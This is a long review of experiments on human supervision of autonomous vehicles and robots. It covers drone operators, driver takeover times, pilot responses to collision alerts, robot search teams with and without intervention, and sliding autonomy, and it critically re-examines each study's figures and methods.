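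People who could combine goals answered some text messages faster and more accurately than those with fixed goals, and rated their own performance highest. The researchers did not measure how quickly operators responded to a vehicle in trouble. The faster replies suggest that operators who could combine goals had attention to spare, but they did not find more targets in these missions.

An earlier planning experiment gave a less encouraging result for mission time. Clare and colleagues describe how Forest and colleagues asked six people to plan drone missions that would reach valuable targets as quickly as possible. The plans that scored best on target value and mission time came from a version in which participants could not change the planner's goals. Participants later said they had also considered other things, such as the risk to the drones. Their changes may have made sense given those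 concerns, even though they lowered the plans' scores on target value and mission time.

### Good corrections and needless ones

Operators often judged a plan by whether it looked logical. Participants in Clare and colleagues' experiment complained that vehicles seemed to stand idle while tasks remained, and one wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". When the final plan looked wrong, trust in the planner fell regardless of the plan's quality. Clare and colleagues also cite work by Hanson and colleagues in which people using a scheduling program for several drones wanted to know why it made its recommendations.

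To find out whether such distrust does harm, an experimenter has to know which proposals were bad. Suppose a planner makes 100 proposals and 20 are bad. An operator who changes 30, including all the bad ones, makes ten needless corrections. An operator who picks 30 at random will, on average, catch six bad ones, make 24 needless corrections and let 14 bad plans through. Both operators change 30 per cent of the plans, the same share as the nine participants in the search experiment, so that share doesn't measure how good the participants' corrections were.

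An explanation from the planner is useful if it makes an operator more like the first of these two people without taking too long to read. An explanation that takes 10 seconds to read would occupy a third of the operator's time if prompts came every 30 seconds, and about 8 per cent if they came every two minutes.

### Long missions with little to do

Operators were fairly busy in all of these sessions, whereas a real surveillance mission can last 8 to 12 hours with few events. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, used the same kind of search, track and destroy mission in a longer session that gave operators very little to do.

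Participants spent most of their time distracted, and their attention to the task declined from hour to hour, but their performance did not necessarily fall. They did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier experiment with a moderate workload. Participants who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking. The best performers either concentrated intensely throughout or stayed engaged by switching their attention back and forth.

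Hart also found that people with little to do made work for themselves, tending towards a similar level of activity whatever the mission required, well above what was necessary. Busier operators did better at searching and at destroying targets, but their activity interfered with the software's tracking. This fits the shorter search experiment, in which people helped find targets but did not improve tracking. The link between activity and performance is a correlation, because Hart did not assign people to be busy or idle, and more capable operators may have found more useful things to do.

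Skills that help in a short session may not help in a long one. The nine people who worked well with the planner in ten-minute sessions had more video-gaming experience than average. In Hart's long missions, people with gaming experience did worse at destroying hostile targets.

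## Experiments on how fast people take over when asked

In the drone simulators, operators often had to notice for themselves that a vehicle needed attention. In a takeover experiment, the machine signals the operator to take over, so researchers know exactly when to start timing. Most of these experiments involve cars.

### The standard experiment

A volunteer in a driving simulator reads, watches a film or types on a tablet while the car drives itself along a motorway. Some minutes later an alarm sounds because, for instance, two crashed cars are blocking the lane, and the volunteer has to brake or steer around them. Researchers use the term "time budget" for the time between the alarm and the collision that would happen if nobody acted.

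When asked to take over, the driver looks up, puts their hands back on the wheel, and then brakes or steers. The usual measure, takeover time, runs from the request to the first braking or steering. Many researchers ignore steering wheel turns below 2 degrees and brake pedal presses below 10 per cent, to exclude movements the driver did not intend. The driver regains stable control later, once they are holding a steady speed and position in the lane.

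Measured takeover time depends on when the experimenter stops timing. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), cites two studies in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations. An experimenter who stopped timing at that point would miss most of the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one.

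### What delays a driver

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies yielded an average takeover time for each of 520 experimental conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between conditions rather than between drivers, so it can't be used to work out how many drivers need more than, say, five seconds.

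The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down for a minute. Those drivers could presumably have acted sooner but had no reason to. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so, since people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. The next table gives the average differences they found in studies that compared two conditions directly.

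| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Car gives a request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
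| Audible request instead of a purely visual one* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a driver much more than watching a film on a mounted screen, partly because moving the hands back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the alarm. UN Regulation 157 requires the car's own screen to switch off, which addresses the smaller of these two delays.

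Age had no consistent effect on how fast people took over, even though some studies compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but take over promptly out of caution.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each condition multiplies the takeover time. In the model, the average is 2.15 seconds when the situation is urgent, the request is audible, and the driver is looking at something but holding nothing. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26 and nearby traffic by 1.20, so both together raise the average to about 3.3 seconds. If the situation is also not urgent, the average is about 5.2 seconds.

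Liang and colleagues repeat the average of 2.72 seconds instead of calculating a new one, so their review does not independently confirm it. They do agree that takeover time varies too much between drivers and situations for any single figure to apply everywhere.

### Takeovers without time pressure

Many takeovers will be routine. For example, a car that can drive itself only on motorways has to hand over control whenever it leaves one. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control with no hazard ahead, after either watching the system or reading a newspaper. The drivers took longer than those in the published emergency experiments, and their takeover times were longer and more varied after reading than after watching.

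*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on two English motorways with Autopilot switched on.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest time to take control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand control back | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Slowest time to hand control back | 23.88 s | 25.16 s |

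The motorway drivers may have been faster for several reasons. In the simulator, drivers had to press a button on a screen, whereas in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a stalk. The researchers had also given the motorway drivers extra training and told them to monitor the Autopilot. Both groups were to take over only when they felt it was safe. A driver who took 25 seconds may have been waiting for a lorry to pass, so the slowest times don't show how long drivers needed to take over.

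Eriksson and colleagues found strong correlations between the simulator times and the motorway times, and concluded that simulators are valid for comparing conditions. However, they had first sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest, and any two lists sorted that way will correlate positively. The result shows that the two distributions had similar shapes, but not that a driver who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

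Handing control back took about as long as taking it. A driver who takes over for a short stretch of roadworks therefore needs several seconds to switch control at each end. This extra time matters little on a long drive but could double the length of a very brief intervention.

### Fast takeovers and good ones

Drivers who have less time to take over respond faster but often drive worse. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given 5 seconds took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds took over after 2.89. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among several in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered severely.

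A driver might grab the wheel 1.5 seconds after the alarm, swerve, overcorrect, and not be steady in the lane until 12 seconds after the alarm. Another might spend 3 seconds checking the road and mirrors, start steering at 4 seconds, and be steady at 7. The first driver takes over 2.5 seconds sooner but reaches stable control 5 seconds later.

Drivers can also take longer to decide what to do than to steady the car. According to earlier research cited in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, drivers in simple traffic can stabilise a car within a few seconds of a request to take over, but tactical decisions benefit from a longer handover. For example, a driver who has to leave at the next exit may keep the car steady in its lane while still working out which lane to be in.

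Researchers don't agree on how to measure a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature, and laboratories use different ones, such as the variation in steering angle or the car's position in its lane. The same takeover can therefore be rated good in one experiment and poor in another.

Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe a curve on which outcomes improve once the time budget exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse when the budget becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The curve is qualitative, so designers can't use it to find the best time budget.

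They also tabulate 11 studies that recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that reported takeover times, the recommended budget was on average 6.00 seconds longer than the takeover time. This margin may partly reflect which budgets the experimenters chose to test. Eight of the 11 studies recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one, so more time might still have helped drivers.

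### The slowest drivers

Takeover times bunch together at the fast end and trail off towards the slow end. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. If individual times follow a lognormal distribution (a common shape for response times) with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, they look like this:

| Share of drivers who have taken over | Time since the request |
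|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s |
| 95% | 5.3 s |
| 99% | 7.4 s |
| 99.9% | 10.7 s |

The table is only an illustration, because it treats all the experiments as one. About one driver in 15 would fail to take over within 5 seconds, even though that is nearly twice the mean time. About one in 600 would fail to take over within 10 seconds, the minimum in Regulation 157.

The few drivers who miss the deadline account for almost all the time a takeover adds to a trip. A driver who responds before the deadline doesn't delay the trip, because the car keeps moving. If every missed deadline leads to a safe stop that delays the trip by ten minutes, the 5-second budget adds an average of about 40 seconds per takeover, and the 10-second budget adds about one second.

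The slowest takeovers are probably slower than the table suggests, because some participants never reacted and researchers left them out of the reported means. Takeover times for drivers who have fallen asleep also belong in a separate distribution from those for drivers who are reading. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, and that their analysis cannot be used to set a safe time budget. The researchers who ran the newspaper experiment similarly asked designers, in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), to look at the range of times as well as the average.

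A car could also adjust how much time it gives each driver to take over. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a particular driver will need in a given situation and adding a safety margin. For example, the car could request a takeover earlier if a camera detected a phone in the driver's hand. This works only if the car detects the obstacle early enough to choose when to make the request, and Liang and colleagues class predictions based on driver-facing cameras as still emerging. Zhang and colleagues would rather give all drivers more time, through longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles.

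### Pilots answering collision alerts

Airliners carry a system, TCAS II, that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and pilots have five seconds to respond. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern tested how quickly remote drone pilots would respond to such alerts. At NASA's Ames Research Center, six licensed pilots with no drone experience each flew four 45-minute missions in simulated airspace around Los Angeles while talking to air traffic control.

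| Arrangement | What happened after an alert | Mean response time | Alerts obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The pilot clicked on the next waypoint, typed an altitude and confirmed it | 10.75 s | 74% |
| Quick entry | The pilot changed the altitude on a control page | 12.20 s | 64% |
| Veto rule | The pilot accepted or rejected the software's change, which took effect after 5 s without an answer | 3.45 s | 90% |
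| Fully automatic | The software changed the altitude and informed the pilot | Not measured | Not reported |

The response times measure different things. Under the veto rule, timing stopped at a single click, and no response could take longer than five seconds because the software acted by itself after that. In the manual and quick-entry arrangements, timing continued until the pilot had finished editing the route. Much of the gap is therefore likely to be time spent typing rather than thinking. The higher compliance under the veto rule may also include alerts that the software acted on because the pilot was too slow to respond.

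The time spent typing still matters for avoiding a collision, though. The simulated drone flew at 90 knots, or about 46 metres per second, so it covered roughly 500 metres during an average manual response and 160 metres during an average one under the veto rule. A satellite link can add a delay of up to two seconds, in which the drone would fly another 93 metres.

Pilots were slowest on average with the quick-entry page, which was meant to speed them up. They complained that the manual and quick-entry edits took too long, and they sometimes started before any alert had sounded. They did so in 42 per cent of responses with quick entry, compared with 6 per cent under the veto rule. Starting early may help in a real conflict, but it also means leaving the planned route for conflicts that might never have produced an alert.

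Kenny and Fern argue that pilots should stay able to override the software, partly because workload was lower under the veto rule than under full automation. Their published ratings hardly support this. Physical workload was 2.2 under the veto rule and 2.3 under full automation, while time pressure was higher under the veto rule (4.4 against 3.9). A better reason to keep an override is that the software might be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show how well pilots would catch a bad response, because the software's responses always followed the alert. The exact times are also uncertain because only six pilots took part.

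### A ground vehicle and a drone that disagree

A car or an aircraft keeps moving while a person responds, but a slow ground robot can stop and wait. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied an unmanned ground vehicle with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead of it. The 33 participants watched simulated drives on a screen. The vehicle stopped at each possible obstacle, and in one of the two missions it asked whether it should continue by itself or hand over control.

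In all the cases Andersson and Othman analysed, the vehicle's own camera showed a clear path. In half of them, the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or fallen logs in the way.

Participants took an average of 3.57 seconds to decide. Conflicting pictures did not make them significantly slower but did make them more likely to take over. They took over in 31.8 per cent of the cases with conflicting pictures and in 7.6 per cent of the others.

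A flaw in the set-up may explain the lack of extra delay. In three of the four types of video, the drone's picture reappeared four to seven seconds before the request, which the researchers had not planned. Participants could start deciding before timing began, so their true decision time may have been two or three times the measured one.

Because the path was in fact clear, every takeover in these cases was needless, though it may have been sensible given what the participant could see. The choice can easily matter more than the time spent making it. If driving past the spot by hand takes 40 seconds longer than letting the vehicle continue, needless takeovers add an average of about 13 seconds per stop when the pictures conflict and 3 seconds when they agree. The difference of 10 seconds is almost three times the average decision time. (Nobody in the experiment actually drove the vehicle,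 so the 40 seconds is an assumption.)

Several participants could not tell how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle instead of leading it. Andersson and Othman suggest displaying the time difference between the two views. This seems likely to prevent some needless takeovers, but they have not tested it. Nearly all participants wanted to keep the drone's view, mostly because it helped them plan ahead, even though it had been wrong half the time in the cases analysed. Andersson and Othman don't recommend removing it.

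Frequent drivers took about two seconds longer to decide than people who rarely or never drove. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the thesis compared several traits, so it could be due to chance.

These participants had watched the vehicle approach each obstacle. A remote worker who joins only after the vehicle has stopped must also open its cameras, find out where it is and work out why it stopped. If these steps take 20 seconds and the decision takes 4, timing only the decision measures a sixth of the wait.

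### What laboratory takeovers leave out

Volunteers in a takeover experiment know they will have to take over, and many do so repeatedly. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people went through more than one condition, so the average of 2.72 seconds includes many practised responses. Drivers were about a second faster the second time, so this average is probably too low for a driver's first request.

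The requests also come far more often than they would in daily use. On the motorway drives, the system asked drivers to take or hand back control every 30 to 45 seconds. The Chalmers participants saw ten stops in about ten minutes. Drivers in such sessions have little time to get bored, whereas attention declined from hour to hour in Hart's drone missions.

Simulators can make people take over faster or slower than they would in a real car. Drivers may feel less urgency because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust simulators to show which conditions slow drivers down, but not exactly how many seconds drivers would take on a real road.

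Road data so far do not show how fast private owners take over. From 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the laboratory figure. Google's test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds over 272 events, according to a company report cited by Eriksson and colleagues. But Google's drivers were professionals whose job was to watch the road, and the other manufacturers' drivers presumably were too. A private owner who is used to the system and is watching a film may take much longer to respond to the first request in three months.

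## Trials of robot teams with and without human intervention

Takeover time measures how quickly a person responded, but not how the task would have gone without intervention. Researchers can estimate the latter by sending the same robots over the same course twice, once with a supervisor who may intervene and once without. These trials are demanding because the robots must be good enough to work unattended, and somebody still has to follow them with an emergency stop.

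### Twelve half-hour searches

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison. It tested how much human operators contributed to Team CSIRO Data61, a team from Australia's national science agency and its partners. The team competed in the Subterranean Challenge, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had robot teams search tunnels and caves for hidden objects. It tied for the highest score in the 2021 final.

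The researchers began with records of four one-hour runs in caves in Queensland. Operators had steered robots by hand for a total of 8.65 minutes (3.6 per cent of the time), mainly to send them into new areas, and this steering led to two extra finds. The robots had needed so little help that the researchers designed an experiment to test whether they needed any.

Over three days at a test site in Brisbane, the team ran 12 searches of 30 minutes each. Each of the three courses had 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin that stood in for a survivor. Two operators each searched every course twice, first with intervention allowed and then without it. Most runs used two tracked robots and one four-legged robot.

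An object counted as found only if the operator submitted its correct type and a location within 5 metres of its true position. The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so the operator checked every detection, even in the autonomous runs. In those runs, the operator could confirm a detection but could not correct it or direct the robots.

In the supervised runs, the operator could steer a robot by joystick, give it a waypoint or mark a region for the team to search first. The robots divided tasks among themselves by bidding and kept exploring while the operator was busy.

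| | With intervention | Without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

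The published total of 81 seems to include two objects that the robots found too late to score. According to the detailed logs, they found 79 within the half hour, which makes the difference 11 objects instead of 9.

### Which team was faster

Robinson and colleagues report that one supervised team reached 15 objects 11 minutes 30 seconds sooner than its autonomous counterpart, while in another pair the autonomous team reached all 16 objects 4 minutes 1 second sooner. Their logged detection times give somewhat smaller gaps, of 8 minutes 47 seconds and 3 minutes 49 seconds. (The gap of 11:30 almost exactly matches the time between the supervised team's fourteenth detection and the autonomous team's fifteenth, so it may be a slip.)

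The next table uses the logged times for all six pairs. For each pair, it compares how long the two teams took to detect the highest number of objects that both reached.

| Course and operator | Found with intervention | Found without | Faster team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, Operator 1 | 15 | 15 | Supervised, by 8 min 47 s |
| Course 1, Operator 2 | 16 | 13 | Autonomous, by 2 min 2 s |
| Course 2, Operator 1 | 14 | 7 | Supervised, by 13 min 54 s |
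| Course 2, Operator 2 | 14 | 14 | Autonomous, by 2 min 32 s |
| Course 3, Operator 1 | 15 | 14 | Supervised, by 3 min 18 s |
| Course 3, Operator 2 | 16 | 16 | Autonomous, by 3 min 49 s |

The supervised teams never found fewer objects than the autonomous ones, but they were faster in only three of the six pairs, all of them Operator 1's. Operator 2's robots were faster without his help every time, and after the last autonomous run he said that "the robots actually covered the course quicker than I did". The split between the operators may be due to chance. If the three faster supervised runs had fallen at random among the six pairs, all three would have gone to the same operator one time in ten.

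Robots can also detect a given number of objects sooner without finishing the search sooner. On course 1, Operator 2's autonomous robots detected 13 objects in 13 minutes 23 seconds, but found no others in the remaining 16 minutes. When he could intervene, the robots took two minutes longer to reach 13 but had detected all 16 after 17 minutes 34 seconds. The supervised run was clearly better for a rescue team that has to find everyone.

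Seven of the 11 extra objects come from Operator 1's runs on course 2, where the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow passage. In the autonomous run, a robot got through the passage, but its software generated no task on the far side and it went no further. The operator thought afterwards that steering it a little farther, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. Another robot in the same run pulled on some temporary fencing, and staff stopped it for more than seven minutes.

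A brief override at the narrow passage would probably have saved a lot of time. Excluding this pair of runs, the supervised teams found 76 objects and the autonomous teams found 72. Intervention therefore made little difference to the total on courses that the robots could already handle.

### Faster detection and slower reports

The two average delays in the first table add up to about 3 minutes 24 seconds from the robot's detection of a find to the operator's submission in the supervised runs, and 1 minute 39 seconds in the autonomous ones. Operators who were directing robots had less time to check pictures.

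In one supervised run, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator looked at the detection after almost 11 minutes and submitted it after 13 minutes 50 seconds. In the matching autonomous run, a robot took 4 minutes 19 seconds to detect the same mannequin, and the operator submitted it after 7 minutes 44 seconds. Rescuers would have received the location about six minutes later in the supervised run, despite the earlier detection.

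Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design. The supervised run always came first, so by the autonomous run the operator had already seen where many of the objects were and could recognise a true detection sooner. Robinson and colleagues also say that reporting as fast as possible was not part of how the team's operators worked. Putting the autonomous run first in half the trials could have separated the effect of familiarity from the effect of a divided workload.

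### How far the field trial can be trusted

The fixed order is a smaller problem for the number of objects found. In the autonomous runs, the operator could not use what he had learned to direct the robots, so his knowledge of the course should have helped only with checking. But the order could still have mattered if, for example, the ground or the robots' condition changed between runs.

Having only two operators is a bigger limitation. Both had taken part in about 100 runs with this system, half of them as lead operator, and knew where the robots tended to get stuck. A less experienced supervisor might have helped less or made things worse. Six pairs are also few for a statistical comparison. Three were ties, and if intervention made no difference, the other three would still all favour the same condition one time in four.

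Besides steering the robots, operators in the supervised runs could correct a location that a robot had got slightly wrong, and one of them said he had scored at least one object that way. Some of the gain in objects therefore came from more accurate location reports. The runs without an operator benefited from radio relays that the researchers had placed in advance for both conditions. In the competition, operators had to decide when robots should drop these relays, so a team without an operator would have needed another way to stay in radio contact.

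The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much the operators drove the robots by hand. It reports an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission, or 7.6 per cent of mission time, but elsewhere puts teleoperation at 1.25 per cent. Neither percentage fits, because 2 minutes 3 seconds is 6.8 per cent of half an hour, or about 2 per cent of the combined time of the robots in a team. By any of these figures, operators drove by hand for only a small part of the time and mostly helped in other ways. Robots spent 70 per cent of mission time in directed autonomy, moving by themselves under the operator's priorities, and 12 per cent exploring without any direction.

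Operators said they drove by hand because the robots' software slowed down near obstacles and paused to plan, while a person with a joystick could drive at full speed. But steering one robot meant losing track of the others. One operator admitted that he had intervened more on a day he was in a bad mood. Another recalled an earlier cave run in which taking over from the software had made robots roll over and damaged them.

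The autonomous runs also showed that even experts can be poor at predicting what robots will do without human intervention. One operator expected the route the robots chose to leave them too little time to cover the course, and was surprised when they covered it quickly. After watching the runs, both operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less.

### Novices, experts and one chance to help

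*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (January 2026), which shares an author with the field trial, tested a wider range of people. Twenty-seven participants watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels, with the same software and the same kind of interface as in the competition. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with AI or robotics, and five were experienced, mostly with the simulator.

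Each tunnel contained a point where the robot would fail, for instance by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much more ground the robot covered. They compared this with the ground it covered without intervention.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, usually when the robot stopped moving or came close to a wall. One participant in the middle group waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was at a wall, because it sometimes found a solution in that time. This is similar to what the waiting rule for temporary stalls recommends.

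Waiting longer explained only part of the difference. Experienced participants pointed their waypoints away from the trouble, while others often gave the robot an awkward final heading that led to detours. In one tunnel, novices and the middle group sent the robot into a narrow passage it could not easily handle.

The robot covered more ground after help from the experienced and middle groups than it did alone. After help from novices, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and some of their waypoints left the robot worse off. Novices nevertheless reported the highest average confidence, at 7.0 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for the middle group, though only 19 people answered.

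In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with help. It met no serious difficulty until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this mistake, and the rest had intervened while the robot was doing well.

The limit of one intervention probably makes people who intervened early look worse than they would in practice. A novice who used the waypoint after a minute could not intervene again when the real failure came, and nobody could correct a waypoint that turned out badly, whereas a supervisor in the field can try again. However, every tunnel contained a planned failure, so the experiment offered more opportunities for useful help than an ordinary mission would.

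The statistics also need caution. The analysis reports 96 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent results left for estimating random variation. Twenty-seven people in four tunnels give 108 results, and subtracting the 12 combinations of tunnel and experience leaves 96. That calculation would suit 108 different people, but each person was tested four times, and someone impatient is likely to step in early in all four tunnels. A comparison of the three experience groups should use the variation between the 27 people, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom. Treating repeated measurements as independent usually makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

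The degrees of freedom in the analysis of ground covered also suggest that the researchers had only one autonomous run in each tunnel. If so, they compared the novices' results with only four robot runs in total, too few to show that novices do not help. The experienced group did better but had only five people. The difference in timing is more believable because the participants' own explanations support it.

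### Whether a correction moves the task forward

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of individual interventions instead of whole missions. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. They took over with a hand controller whenever they thought the arm was failing or making too little progress. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

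The researchers also trained a reference controller for each task and used it to estimate how many steps remained from any position. With that estimate, they could score each takeover:

progress = (steps remaining before − steps remaining after) ÷ steps taken

A 20-step takeover that reduces the remaining work from 100 steps to 80 scores 1, meaning it made progress as fast as the reference controller would have. A reduction to 90 scores 0.5, and an increase to 110 scores −0.5.

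Takeovers scored below 1 in 83 per cent of cases. In 30.1 per cent they scored below zero, meaning the arm was further from finishing when the person let go than when they took over. When single actions were compared, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

A slow correction can still save time. If the arm was making no progress, a takeover that scores 0.5 is an improvement, even though an expert would have been twice as fast. A takeover that scores −0.5 may also be worthwhile if the arm was about to drop the object. The scores measure how well people moved the task forward, but not what the arm would have done without the takeover.

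The reference controller may also have undervalued some human actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often solved a task differently from the trained robot, for example by grasping an object from the other side. A controller with little training on such a grasp could overestimate the steps remaining after it. The hand controller's restricted movements may also have made people clumsier. People's actions were closer to the best possible when they demonstrated a whole task from the start than when they took over halfway.

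People tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed for a while. The quality of the arm's latest action differed little between moments when they intervened and moments when they did not. To test this, the researchers applied a rule for predicting interventions to records they had not used to build it.

| Basis of the prediction | Share of human interventions predicted | Share of predictions that were correct |
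|---|---|---|
| Recent lack of progress | 60.6% | 17.5% |
| A poor current action | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Random guesses at the usual human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Lack of progress was the best of these signals, but more than four in five predictions based on it were wrong. People evidently let many stalls continue. Some may have been waiting for the arm to recover, and others may not have noticed. The records do not show which, although the two explanations have opposite implications for whether the person should have responded sooner.

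### Time under human control

A robot that needs less steering gives its supervisor more time for other work. Ma, He and colleagues (2026, *AURA*) built a pavement robot that a supervisor can redirect with a short text, a path drawn on the camera image or an arrow for speed and direction. The robot then does the detailed driving itself. In a small trial on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres, they compared it with three other control systems.

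| System | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|
| AURA | 1.73% |
| NoMaD | 9.74% |
| CityWalker | 14.56% |
| Gemini | 16.9% |

On a 30-minute trip, these shares correspond to about half a minute for AURA and three to five minutes for the others. Ma and colleagues do not report how long each system took to complete the routes, so it is unclear whether the trip ended sooner.

The time under human control also excludes the time a supervisor spends watching. Someone had to be ready to intervene for safety throughout these trials. If that person has to watch the robot for the whole half hour, reducing the steering from three minutes to half a minute does not free them to supervise a second robot.

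Ma and colleagues also report 16.99 emergency interventions per 100 metres for AURA in the trial, or about one every six metres. This rate is hard to interpret. At an assumed walking speed of 1 metre per second, 100 metres takes 100 seconds, and 1.73 per cent of that is 1.7 seconds, so each intervention would have lasted about a tenth of a second. The rate may count something other than separate interventions. The comparison of control time is more useful, although 16 routes are too few to establish the exact percentages.

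The same paper includes a larger test on recorded video, in which software decided at each frame whether a person would need to take over. It assumed that every takeover lasted 2 seconds, so the test can be used to compare how often systems need help, but it doesn't measure how long a real person takes to understand the scene and draw a path.

### Building a frame with and without an operator

Some experiments have timed the same task under different divisions of labour between people and robots. In sliding autonomy, control of a task, or part of it, can pass back and forth between person and machine during the work. Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) tested this approach in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, using three robots that built a square frame from four beams and four corner pieces.

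The corner pieces stood on wheels and rolled away if pushed, to roughly imitate assembly in space. One robot therefore held a corner still while another inserted the beam, and a third supplied the camera view. Without human intervention, the robots took an average of 7.3 minutes per side of the square.

| Arrangement | Who could bring the operator in |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nobody |
| System-initiative | The robots, by asking for help |
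| Mixed-initiative | The robots or the operator |
| Teleoperation | The operator controlled everything throughout |

Full autonomy was consistently faster than teleoperation but less reliable. Both forms of sliding autonomy were nearly as fast as full autonomy. Heger and Singh (2006) report the same pattern in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, with sliding autonomy nearly as reliable as teleoperation.

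Slowing the robots slightly can save time overall if it prevents failures. Suppose the robots fail on one attempt in four, a failed attempt also takes 7.3 minutes, and somebody then resets the parts for another try. Each completed side takes an average of 7.3 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.7 minutes, not counting the resets. If occasional help lengthens an attempt to 8 minutes but prevents all failures, the frame is finished sooner. With these figures, help saves time whenever the robots would fail on more than about 9 per cent of attempts.

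Sellner and colleagues designed the robots to make a similar comparison before asking for help. The software used records of how long robots and people spent on each part of the work, and allowed for the operator's learning and the time needed to understand the scene. For example, if each attempt takes 60 seconds and works half the time, the robots will need 120 seconds on average. If an operator needs 30 seconds to understand the scene and 50 to insert the beam, asking is faster, as long as the operator is free.

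While the operator controlled one robot, the other two kept monitoring its progress and doing their own parts of the job, so an intervention did not have to delay all three.

A further experiment examined how quickly an operator who had been busy elsewhere could understand the scene. More information generally made people's understanding more accurate, but beyond a certain amount, it took longer to absorb than it saved in response time. An interface that shows everything may therefore be better suited to a difficult repair than to a simple request for permission.

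Evidence on operator workload is mixed. Sellner and colleagues found that sliding autonomy was clearly less work than teleoperation, and that people differed on which of its two forms they preferred. However, *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005) reported that mental demand rose in direct proportion to the gain in efficiency. An operator who could help one robot team this way for an hour might not manage several teams all day.

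### Switching between joystick and autopilot

*Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison for driving a single robot. Participants took a simulated robot through a small maze and back, as quickly and safely as they could. Each person completed the course in three ways: with a joystick, by clicking destinations on a map for the robot to reach by itself, and with a button to switch between the two. The analysis covers 23 people.

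In one area of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor, which made the robot worse at navigating. In the other, the operator had to say whether the two objects on each of ten cards were the same shape seen from different angles, which made it hard to concentrate on steering. The robot passed through both areas on the way out and on the way back.

Chiou and colleagues concluded that a person who can switch between the joystick and the robot's own navigation may outperform either one alone in various circumstances. In a made-up example, the joystick takes 60 seconds in the noisy area and 100 in the area with the cards, while the robot's navigation takes 100 and 60. Crossing both areas on a return trip takes 320 seconds with either one alone, but 240 with the faster one in each area. Even if four switches add 5 seconds each, switching saves a minute.

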